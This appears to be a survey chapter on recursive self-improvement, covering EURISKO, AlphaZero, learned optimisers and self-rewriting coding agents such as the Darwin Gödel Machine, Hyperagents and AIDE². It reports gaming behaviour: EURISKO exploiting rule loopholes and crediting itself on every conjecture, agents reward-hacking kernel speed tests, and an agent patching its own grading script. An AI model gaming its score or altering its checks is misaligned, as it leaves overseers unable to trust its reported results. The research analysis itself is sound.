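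Lenat also acknowledged that the program had found loopholes and learned little about naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Most of these discoveries were useless outside the game, and many stopped working after the rule change, though the more general heuristics, such as a preference for nearly extreme designs, still worked.

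EURISKO's results in other domains were uneven. It found a useful new device for three-dimensional computer chips. In mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. One early rule earned almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every promising conjecture, and Lenat had to prevent the rest of the system from modifying a small core of code. He had also stored the control program where EURISKO could edit it, but those edits "always resulted in bugs".

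EURISKO therefore partly reached the fourth degree. It rewrote the heuristics it used to rewrite heuristics, but it never improved the program that ran them. It stopped improving despite this recursion.

Lenat first attributed EURISKO's poor results in mathematics to the subject itself, which great minds had already explored thoroughly, and he also suspected the rigid way EURISKO stored its mathematical knowledge. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase, who built a successor called CYRANO at MIT, argued more generally that a discovery program can keep going only if the process that produces its concepts can also use them as raw material. AM's step from lists to numbers did not meet this condition. The rule behind it looked for structure in lists, and its output had no structure left to find, so the rule fired only once.

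Lenat came to think that his programs mainly lacked knowledge. Learning happens "at the fringe of what one already knows", Lenat (1995) wrote, and his programs had very little knowledge to build on. In 1984 he turned to CYC, a project to write down a million pieces of common sense by hand. His explanation and Haase's are compatible, but for decades outsiders could check neither against the program because Lenat kept the code to himself. According to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer found it in a Stanford archive in 2023, after Lenat's death. Another user has since got it running.

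### AlphaZero

No human filtered the output of AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes its neural network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability *p* for each legal move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random. Training then repeats the following loop.

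1. The program searches from the current position, running 800 simulations. Each one follows moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far or that the search has seldom tried. It stops at a new position, which the network scores.
2. The program counts how often the search went down each first move. The shares, π, are usually a better guide than *p*, because they include what the search found further on. It picks its move according to π.
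3. It plays both sides to the end in this way and records the result *z*.
4. The network's weights shift so that *p* moves towards π and *v* moves towards *z*. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training minimises (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*.
5. The adjusted network guides the next searches.

The loop works because a network with search plays much better than the same network without it. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. That gap implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search. The network therefore always has a stronger player to imitate, which is the same network with search. Once it has learned from the search results, the next search starts from better guesses and looks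 further ahead.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, a leading chess engine | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion shogi program | won 91 per cent of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61 per cent of games |

Training was this fast because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. On a single chip, generating the chess games would have taken about five years, and the Go games nearly 180 years.

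AlphaZero solved the problem that had stopped Samuel. Its large network forms its own features of a position, so nobody has to list them in advance. DeepMind set the rules of the game, the layout of the network, the search method and the formula for learning, and none of these changed during training. This puts AlphaZero at the second of the four degrees. In chess it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and gained much less in the remaining five. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game.

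Self-play can also leave weaknesses uncorrected, because the program's only opponent shares them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones, a method that a strong human player could learn. Samuel's program had a similar weakness at a far lower level of play.

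### Programs that find learning rules

AlphaZero never changed its learning formula, so a natural next step is to have a machine find a better one. In the simplest rule for training a network, every weight *w* moves a small step against its gradient *g*, which measures how the error changes with that weight:

*w* ← *w* − η*g*

The number η sets the size of the step. Programs that apply such rules are called optimisers. Engineers have designed many by hand, and Adam is the most widely used.

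In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the formula with a small neural network and trained that network to train others. It beat the hand-designed rules on the kind of problem it was trained on and on some similar ones, but it failed when the researchers changed the type of artificial neuron in the network it was training. VeLO, a learned optimiser that Metz, Harrison and colleagues presented in 2022, was much more versatile and needed no tuning. However, it took about 4,000 TPU-months of computing to produce and did poorly on models much larger than those it was trained on.

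In these systems a hand-designed optimiser trained the learned one. Metz, Freeman and colleagues removed the hand-designed optimiser in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021). They started a population of random learned optimisers and had them train one another, with a fixed selection rule copying the better ones. Progress was slow at first, then sped up as the optimisers got better at training themselves. This is a small-scale example of the fourth degree, with a real feedback loop and no language model. But only the weights of a small network could change, and the researchers chose the tasks on which the optimisers got better at training networks.

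AutoML-Zero, from Google, searched over whole programs. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave it 65 basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, and started from empty programs. An evolutionary search made random changes and kept the programs that learned best on small image-sorting tasks. It rediscovered linear models, then a two-layer neural network trained by gradients, and then several refinements that researchers already use. Its best program told pairs of image classes apart with 84.1 per cent accuracy, against 82.2 per cent for a standard two-layer network. Searching so freely made good programs hard to find, since even for very simple problems only about one candidate in 10¹² may be any good.

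The search behind Lion gave up some of that freedom by starting from a version of Adam. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues evolved optimisers on small tasks, tested the winners on larger ones and simplified the best program by hand. The result fits on three lines, where *m* is a running average of past gradients and λ is a small constant that shrinks the weights:

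*u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)
*w* ← *w* − η(*u* + λ*w*)
*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

The sign function makes the step for every weight the same size, so the gradients determine only its direction. Lion needs less memory than Adam and reduced the computing needed to train some image generators by a factor of up to 2.3. Its advantage disappeared with small batches of data. Lion also made no difference to the evolutionary search that found it, because that search does not use this kind of optimiser.

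The most striking result is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), a population of agents played 57 Atari games. A separate network received each agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and produced targets for the agent to learn towards. Some targets were for predictions with no assigned meaning, so the system could develop its own concepts of what is worth predicting. The researchers then adjusted this separate network so that agents following its targets earned more reward.

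The resulting learning rule, Disco57, beat every published rule on the Atari games, including MuZero's. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that plays without being told the rules of the game. Disco57 also worked on games that were not used to discover it. Agents trained with it beat all published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and would have placed third among more than 40 entrants in a contest on the difficult dungeon game NetHack. A second version, discovered on 103 environments, reached human level on the survival game Crafter.

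That is much wider transfer than AlphaZero's skill at chess shows. A better way of learning is useful wherever there is something similar to learn, though the agents still had to learn each new game from the beginning. AutoML-Zero, Lion and Disco57 all belong to the third degree because a fixed outer process rewrote the learning procedure. For Disco57, that process was a hand-designed form of reinforcement learning. A fourth-degree version would use the discovered rule to search for a better rule to replace it.

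### The bootstrap fallacy

Long before most of these systems were built, and after decades in which learning programs stopped improving at a disappointingly low level, researchers called the hope that a program could improve itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes the irony that people most often cited AM and EURISKO as examples of the fallacy because they had come closest to succeeding.

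Hall accepted that the verdict was true of many programs but asked whether it was true of all possible ones. A calculating machine can do only some calculations until its design reaches a certain level, after which it can do any calculation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. Learning might have a similar threshold, and every program so far might have fallen short of it.

The best theoretical argument against such a threshold is that a system needs a bias towards some patterns to learn quickly, and the stronger that bias, the narrower the system becomes. A system without strong biases, such as universal search, is general but hopelessly slow. Hall replied that a community can solve problems an individual can't, because its members have different biases and some will suit the problem. He also pointed out that evolution works by search, so by this argument it should have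 stalled at single-celled life.

What persuaded him most was science. Individual scientists get stuck and die, but science as a whole shows no sign of a ceiling, so a machine that could emulate a scientific community would have none either. This is a good reason to reject the fallacy as a law about all possible systems. It is weaker evidence for a seed, since science has had human-level minds from the start and constantly takes in new observations. Hall drew a similar conclusion himself. He expected unlimited feedback only from a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and therefore a slow takeoff. (He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which now looks like the wrong order.)

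### A fixed space, a fixed goal and a closed world

The narrow systems stopped improving at very different levels, from average play in checkers to superhuman play in Go. Each could make only certain kinds of changes to itself, and a person had to make the rest.

| System | What it could change | What a person had to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samuel's program | The choice and weights of 38 terms | Any new term |
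| EURISKO | Heuristics, concepts and slots | Working control code, and the basics of each new field |
| AlphaZero | The weights of its network | The network's layout, the search and the learning formula |
| AutoML-Zero | Programs made from 65 operations | Any new operation, and the evolutionary search |
| Disco57 | The rule by which agents learn | The method of finding rules |

Allowing more kinds of change is not enough to solve the problem, and Haase worked out why for discovery programs. If a program can combine only the concepts it began with, as Samuel's did, the number of possible new ones is limited and it will use them up. If it can also combine its own inventions, as EURISKO did, the number grows exponentially with each round, and the program needs ever better judgement about where to look. Lenat reckoned that about one in 500 plausible chip designs was interesting, which made the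 search worthwhile. At one in a billion, the search would have been hopeless with the computers of the 1980s.

A system with a fixed goal acquires only the abilities that the goal rewards, so AlphaZero would gain nothing from learning to read. However, a fixed goal need not stop a system from getting better at pursuing it, and a broad enough goal might reward almost any skill. These systems made only narrow gains because their goals were narrow, so we can't infer from them what a broader goal would do.

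A closed world helps a system improve itself but also limits what it can discover. A game or simulator can easily score millions of attempts, and AlphaZero and EURISKO's fleets would have been impossible without that. But it contains only what people put into it. Lenat gave the example of a discovery program that experiments in a simulator built on Newton's physics. The program might find Newton's laws, or Lagrange's version of them, but never Einstein's.

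So the record supports the bootstrap fallacy for systems with these restrictions, but it doesn't extend to systems without them. The first restriction has since loosened the most. A language model can propose a change to almost any program, drawing on much of what people have written about programming. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models this way to search for better algorithms. These models have a large part of the knowledge Lenat thought his programs lacked, and nobody had to type it in by hand.

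## Agents that rewrite their own code

The hardest question in premise 2 is whether a system can change the part of itself that makes improvements, and so become better at improving itself. Coding agents are a natural test of this because rewriting their own harness takes much the same skills as their ordinary work.

Since 2023, researchers have built a series of such agents with much the same design. A language model with fixed weights works inside a harness. In each round, the system uses the model to write a change to the harness, tries the changed version on a set of tasks, and keeps it if it does well enough. Later rounds build on the versions that were kept. This avoids both of the problems that make the Gödel machine impractical, because the model proposes sensible changes and a test score replaces the proof.

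An agent's score can rise even if its procedure for improving itself hasn't improved. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) requires a better procedure to produce better systems from the same starting point and with the same budget, a stricter standard that few experiments have met.

### Two early systems

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that they called the seed improver. Given another program and a way of scoring it, the seed improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then applied the improver to itself:

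Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The improver from the previous round, Iₜ₋₁, appears twice because it is both the editor and the program being edited. L is the language model. The score û is the average quality of other programs after an improver has worked on them, so it directly measures skill at improving programs.

After one to three rounds with GPT-4, the improvers did better on new examples of a puzzle about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. One improver also beat the seed on five tasks not used to develop it, raising the score on one of them, a standard logic problem, from 21 to 75 per cent. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improvers got worse. This fits Yudkowsky's condition that a seed needs some intelligence before it can achieve anything. Zelikman and colleagues do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changes.

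STOP edited a small program that worked on puzzles. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the same idea to a whole coding agent, SICA. In each round, the best agent so far did the editing. They judged agents half on task performance, a quarter on cost and a quarter on speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the share of problems solved rose from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47 per cent in round 9, 27 per cent in round 13 and 53 per cent in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by seven points.

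SICA gained little on hard mathematics and science questions. Its harness included o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, which already did well on these questions without the harness. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some reasoning steps SICA added to its harness interrupted the model's reasoning and lowered the score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system that always edits its best version can get stuck, because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to something better later. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) addressed this by keeping an archive of every working agent. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, which could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times.

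1. It chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It writes a request for one general improvement, in the form of a bug report.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
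5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks that the agent solves, and n is the number of working offspring it has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working offspring gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no offspring gets about 0.047, so the system still picks it roughly half as often as the first.

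The best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first solved 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing files by line and replacing a single passage of text. They also started making several attempts at a task and using another model call to pick the best. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

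Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are for a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

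For premise 2, the relevant version is the one in which the first agent makes every edit. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Letting the improved agents do the editing added another 11 points. It also left about 51 per cent of new agents still able to edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit.

That is evidence of a better improver, but the full run cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The better agents tended to cost more to run, so some of the 11 points may come from extra spending. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison with matched budgets, in which automatic changes to a harness did not consistently beat using more computation on each answer.

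The part of the improver that could change was also small. Improved agents carried out requests better, but o1 still wrote those requests from a prompt that the researchers had designed and the system couldn't edit. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that final scores and comparisons of this kind don't show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it. A system could also make progress by trying many generally useful edits and building on those that happened to work.

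The improved harness, developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, where the first agent scored 14.2. The harness developed on Polyglot, with o3-mini solving the tasks, transferred much less well. With Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, it beat the original harness by little more than one point.

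The design assumes that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself, which isn't always true even though both involve coding. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. Their system therefore chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform. Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one at 78.3 per cent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, but that system used a different language model, so the score doesn't show how much the improvement loop contributed.

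### Letting the system edit its improver

The assumption that an agent good at its tasks is also good at improving itself probably doesn't hold outside programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., March 2026), which shares some authors with the Darwin Gödel Machine, removed the need for this assumption by making the part of the system that produces improvements editable too.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. Both parts start out very simple. The task agent makes a single call to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent receives the locations of the code and past results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to change any part of the code, but no guidance on how to diagnose a failure or what to try. An archive like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine stores the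 resulting hyperagents.

On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one, although its designers had not tailored it to programming. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. They then ran it on two other tasks at once:

- Paper review, in which the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- Robot training, in which the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised on walking forward. The final test was a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible, for which jumping works better than standing tall.

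The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each.

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

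The full system did significantly better than the version with a fixed meta agent on both tasks, but scores of zero exaggerate the difference in paper review. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, whereas a coin toss would get half of the decisions right. An agent that failed the first few trials of either task also got zero for everything it had not yet attempted. Part of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from learning how to submit an answer. Still, an editable meta agent learned to do this, while a fixed one usually failed to in 100 rounds.

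The full system's lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant. Still, its initially crude improver had at least caught up with one that researchers designed for the purpose.

### Testing the improver on a new task

Zhang and colleagues then tested the meta agents separately from the task agents. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They stopped each meta agent from changing itself any further and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. Their measure, which they call improvement@50, is

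test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

The researchers chose the best agent on separate validation problems, so the test problems did not influence the choice. They also moved each of a hyperagent's two parts separately to find out which one mattered.

| Moved from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
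| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This comparison nearly meets the standard of equal starts and equal budgets. Two meta agents started from the same simple task agent and ran for the same number of rounds, and the one with experience of paper review and robot training did far better at a task that was new to it. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the same test, so its earlier success had depended on what people built into it for each task.

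The experienced meta agents had written themselves tools to track their work. One tool recorded the scores of past versions and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes between rounds. One note recorded that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh and that version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining them. A later note recorded that a subsequent change had overcorrected, so that the reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers. Such tools would help with almost any task, which explains why the skill carried over.

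The untrained meta agent was a weak baseline, since in the typical run it could not put the answers into the right format. Results also varied a lot between runs. Moving only the task agent gave a median gain of 0.100, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.560.

In a further experiment, the experienced hyperagents kept changing themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task. They reached 0.640, which was not significantly different from the 0.610 reached by hyperagents that started from scratch. The earlier experience gave them a head start but no clear advantage by the end. Continuing to edit the meta agent did not help much either, since hyperagents with a frozen meta agent had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds. Zhang and colleagues note that gains get harder at higher scores. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader for this benchmark, scored 0.670. Starting from that grader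 and an experienced meta agent, the system reached 0.700. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### AIDE²

A system that improves at AI research would matter more for the argument about seeds than one that improves at tasks with little connection to building AI, such as paper review or robot training, because it could use the same skill in the next round. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system, AIDE², at the company Weco AI and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. AIDE² also has the strictest accounting of any of these systems.

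AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and a measure to improve, such as the accuracy of a model that the code trains. The agent tries one change after another until it has spent a fixed amount of money on the language model and on running the code. Then it submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and tests the new version on a set of such tasks.

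Each task has two scores. The research agent sees the public score while it works. The private score comes from data that it never sees, and only this one counts towards the agent's grade:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ private score of the solution that agent *a* submits for task *t*

The sum runs over all T tasks, which cover training machine-learning models, finding good methods for competition-style optimisation puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if its grade is the highest so far.

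An agent that only tunes its solutions to the public score gains nothing, because those solutions won't do as well on the private data. In three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public scores. Every agent gets the same budget for each task, so a rewrite also can't win by using a larger budget, as the improved agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine may have done.

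The main run lasted eight days and needed no human help. Of 99 proposed rewrites, the system accepted 7, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had spent two years developing, scored 0.749. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The highest of about a hundred noisy grades is likely to be partly luck, so benchmarks that were not used in the selection give better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues used four. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions and FML-Bench of realistic research code. The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, required the agents to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used in the selection. AIDE₀ is the starting agent, and the other numbers give the step at which the system accepted the agent.

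| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | Weather forecasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The gains over the starting agent are large and appear on all four benchmarks. The lead over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench, small on MLE-Bench and well within the margin of error on FML-Bench. The weather result looks the most dramatic, but it covers a single task with three attempts per agent. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the weather model's numerical methods in every attempt, while the starting agent and the human-built agent found a comparable solution at most once.

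### What the rewrites changed

AIDE₀ always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It gives more turns to strategies that have worked but keeps trying the others. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution so far under a different strategy.

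The other large change was to the prompts. AIDE₀ included the full history of earlier attempts in every request to the language model, so its prompts kept growing. AIDE₈₅ sends a short summary and adds recent error messages only when at least 15 per cent of attempts have failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than AIDE₀'s, depending on the benchmark. When a run is limited by cost, shorter prompts leave more money for further attempts.

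So part of what AIDE² discovered was how to use fewer resources. The robot agent in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, which had a fixed limit on requests, also learned to use fewer of them. Such efficiency is a real improvement in a research agent, but the gains run out, because a prompt that is already 50 times shorter can't be cut much further.

One addition to AIDE₈₅ was a rule meant to stop it from submitting a solution that scored high by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule over the agent's test runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. They say it remains unclear which components drive the agent's performance.

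Self-improvement also reduced reward hacking, although nothing in the grade rewarded this directly. The researchers tested the agents on writing kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics chip. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used each kernel in training a real model, and counted it as reward hacking if it had seemed more than 2 per cent faster but then crashed or lost over half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55 per cent for AIDE₀ to 32 per cent for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent. The test covered 38 cases, so the difference between AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent was about three cases.

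AIDE₈₅ also came across a grading script that crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed, and it added a patch that fixed the fault. The patch was harmless, but it shows that a rewrite of the agent could affect how the grading ran.

The new harness also helped other language models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with AIDE₈₅, while Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1,796 with AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness.

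### The ignition test

The human-built agent ran the outer loop from beginning to end using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used Gemini 3 Flash. The seven accepted rewrites changed only the agent being improved (X in Liu and colleagues' notation) and not the improver (I), so they do not show that the improver got better. The main run therefore belongs to the third of the four degrees, as AutoML-Zero does, although the agent it improved could in principle take over the job of improving.

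Srikanth and colleagues tried this in what they call the ignition test. They argue that progress can speed up only if a new agent is better at running the outer loop than the agent that discovered it. They put AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop in three runs and the human-built agent in three others. All six runs started by rewriting AIDE₄₇ and lasted 50 steps.

The runs under AIDE₄₇ ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those under the human-built agent at 0.782. The AIDE₄₇ runs neared their final grade after about 20 steps, and the others after about 40. The researchers call this result inconclusive, though the difference in speed would be important if it were real. They claim only that AIDE₄₇ showed no obvious loss of ability in the role.

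Three runs on each side are too few because chance enters at both levels. A research agent may do well or badly on a task by luck, which makes its grade uncertain. If a lucky grade then leads the outer loop to accept a poor rewrite, every later step builds on it. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of runs needed on each side is about

16 × (spread between runs / difference to detect)²

for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose, as an illustration, that final grades typically vary by 0.01 between runs. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take 16 runs on each side, and detecting one of 0.005 would take 64.

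More runs might not be enough. The original run ended at 0.778, almost exactly where both sides of the ignition test ended. This may be a coincidence, or the selection tasks may have had so little room left for improvement that even a much better improver would end with the same grade. Testing the final agents on the held-out benchmarks would also be necessary, and Srikanth and colleagues say that doing both this and the extra runs would cost too much.

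A conclusive test would also have to specify in advance whether the final grade or the speed of progress counts, since the two supported different conclusions here. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* does this by registering its criteria for a better improver before the experiment.

Comparing AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent in the outer loop tests whether AIDE₄₇ is a better improver than the agent that discovered it. But AIDE₄₇ descends from AIDE₀, so to learn whether the rewrites made the agent a better improver, AIDE₀ would also have to run the outer loop. AIDE₄₇ might be far better than AIDE₀ in that role and still only equal the human-built agent. Showing that improvement continues would require several generations of agents, each producing a successor that runs the loop better than it does.

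Together, the hyperagent and AIDE² results suggest that self-improvement can turn a crude improver into a decent one but has yet to produce one that beats a good human design. The experienced meta agents easily beat a very basic one. But the hyperagents' lead over a system that researchers had adapted by hand was too small to be sure of, and AIDE₄₇ only matched Weco's own agent. So premise 2 holds in a modest form, since changes can reach the improver and make it better, at least when it starts out weak.

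### What the loops could not change

In all of these systems, people kept control of the language model's weights, the set of tasks, and the rule for deciding which versions to keep.

If the model's weights are fixed, a harness can only make better use of abilities the model already has. That may be why SICA gained so little where o3-mini was already strong, and why AIDE₈₅ did not improve Fable 5's performance on MLE-Bench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the script that trains its own model, since the agents write Python. They left this step out because training a model takes so much computation.

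The choice of tasks determines what the system gets better at. In the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang argues that a truly self-improving system would need only one very general instruction and would work out the smaller goals itself. He says people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, is more optimistic about how soon this will change. He told the magazine in July 2026 that he saw a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five.

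Liu and colleagues point out that even when a system can edit its meta agent, the part that proposes improvements, its evaluation and acceptance rule can stay fixed. Hyperagents could rewrite how they proposed changes, but in the main experiments they could not alter how the system chose parents or scored the results. AIDE² followed a fixed rule of always keeping the agent with the highest grade. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the system can also search for better evaluators, but a new evaluator must first pass a check against known correct answers that the system does not control.

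## The dependence on an outside score

The coding agents could rewrite most of their own code, but people chose the score that decided which changes to keep. In nearly all current optimisation systems, such a score is the goal. Omohundro's chess robot represents its goal and has reasons to protect it, whereas a current system usually has only a function that someone else wrote, which scores each candidate and which the system cannot replace. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 self-improving systems, 69 per cent of which improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a quantity to maximise.

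An outside score makes improvement possible because it separates a language model's few good suggestions from its many bad ones. But the system then gets better only at what the score measures, and only on problems for which somebody can write a score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that in science generally, such systems can work only in "domains with evaluators".

### AlphaEvolve

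Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how much a system can achieve within this limit. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that a person decides what to improve and the system works out how to do it.

1. The person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude.
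2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of programs, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model replies with edits to the parent. The original version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and tests the new program, starting with small, easy cases so that a bad program costs little.
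5. The program goes into the database with its scores. The database keeps a varied population of good programs, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of suggestions from its language model and evolved one short function at a time. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can change hundreds of lines of code. It can also use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolution, so that the model always started from the original program, the results got clearly worse.

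AlphaEvolve improves its own method of improvement in a small way, because it also evolves instructions that the language model writes for its own prompts. The model itself stays the same. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that all the discovery happens while the model is running, without any training on the problem.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used it to improve a bound on how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their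 size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program that took about five hours to run on one graphics chip. The researchers then recomputed the result in exact fractions, because a rounding error could otherwise have been mistaken for an improvement.

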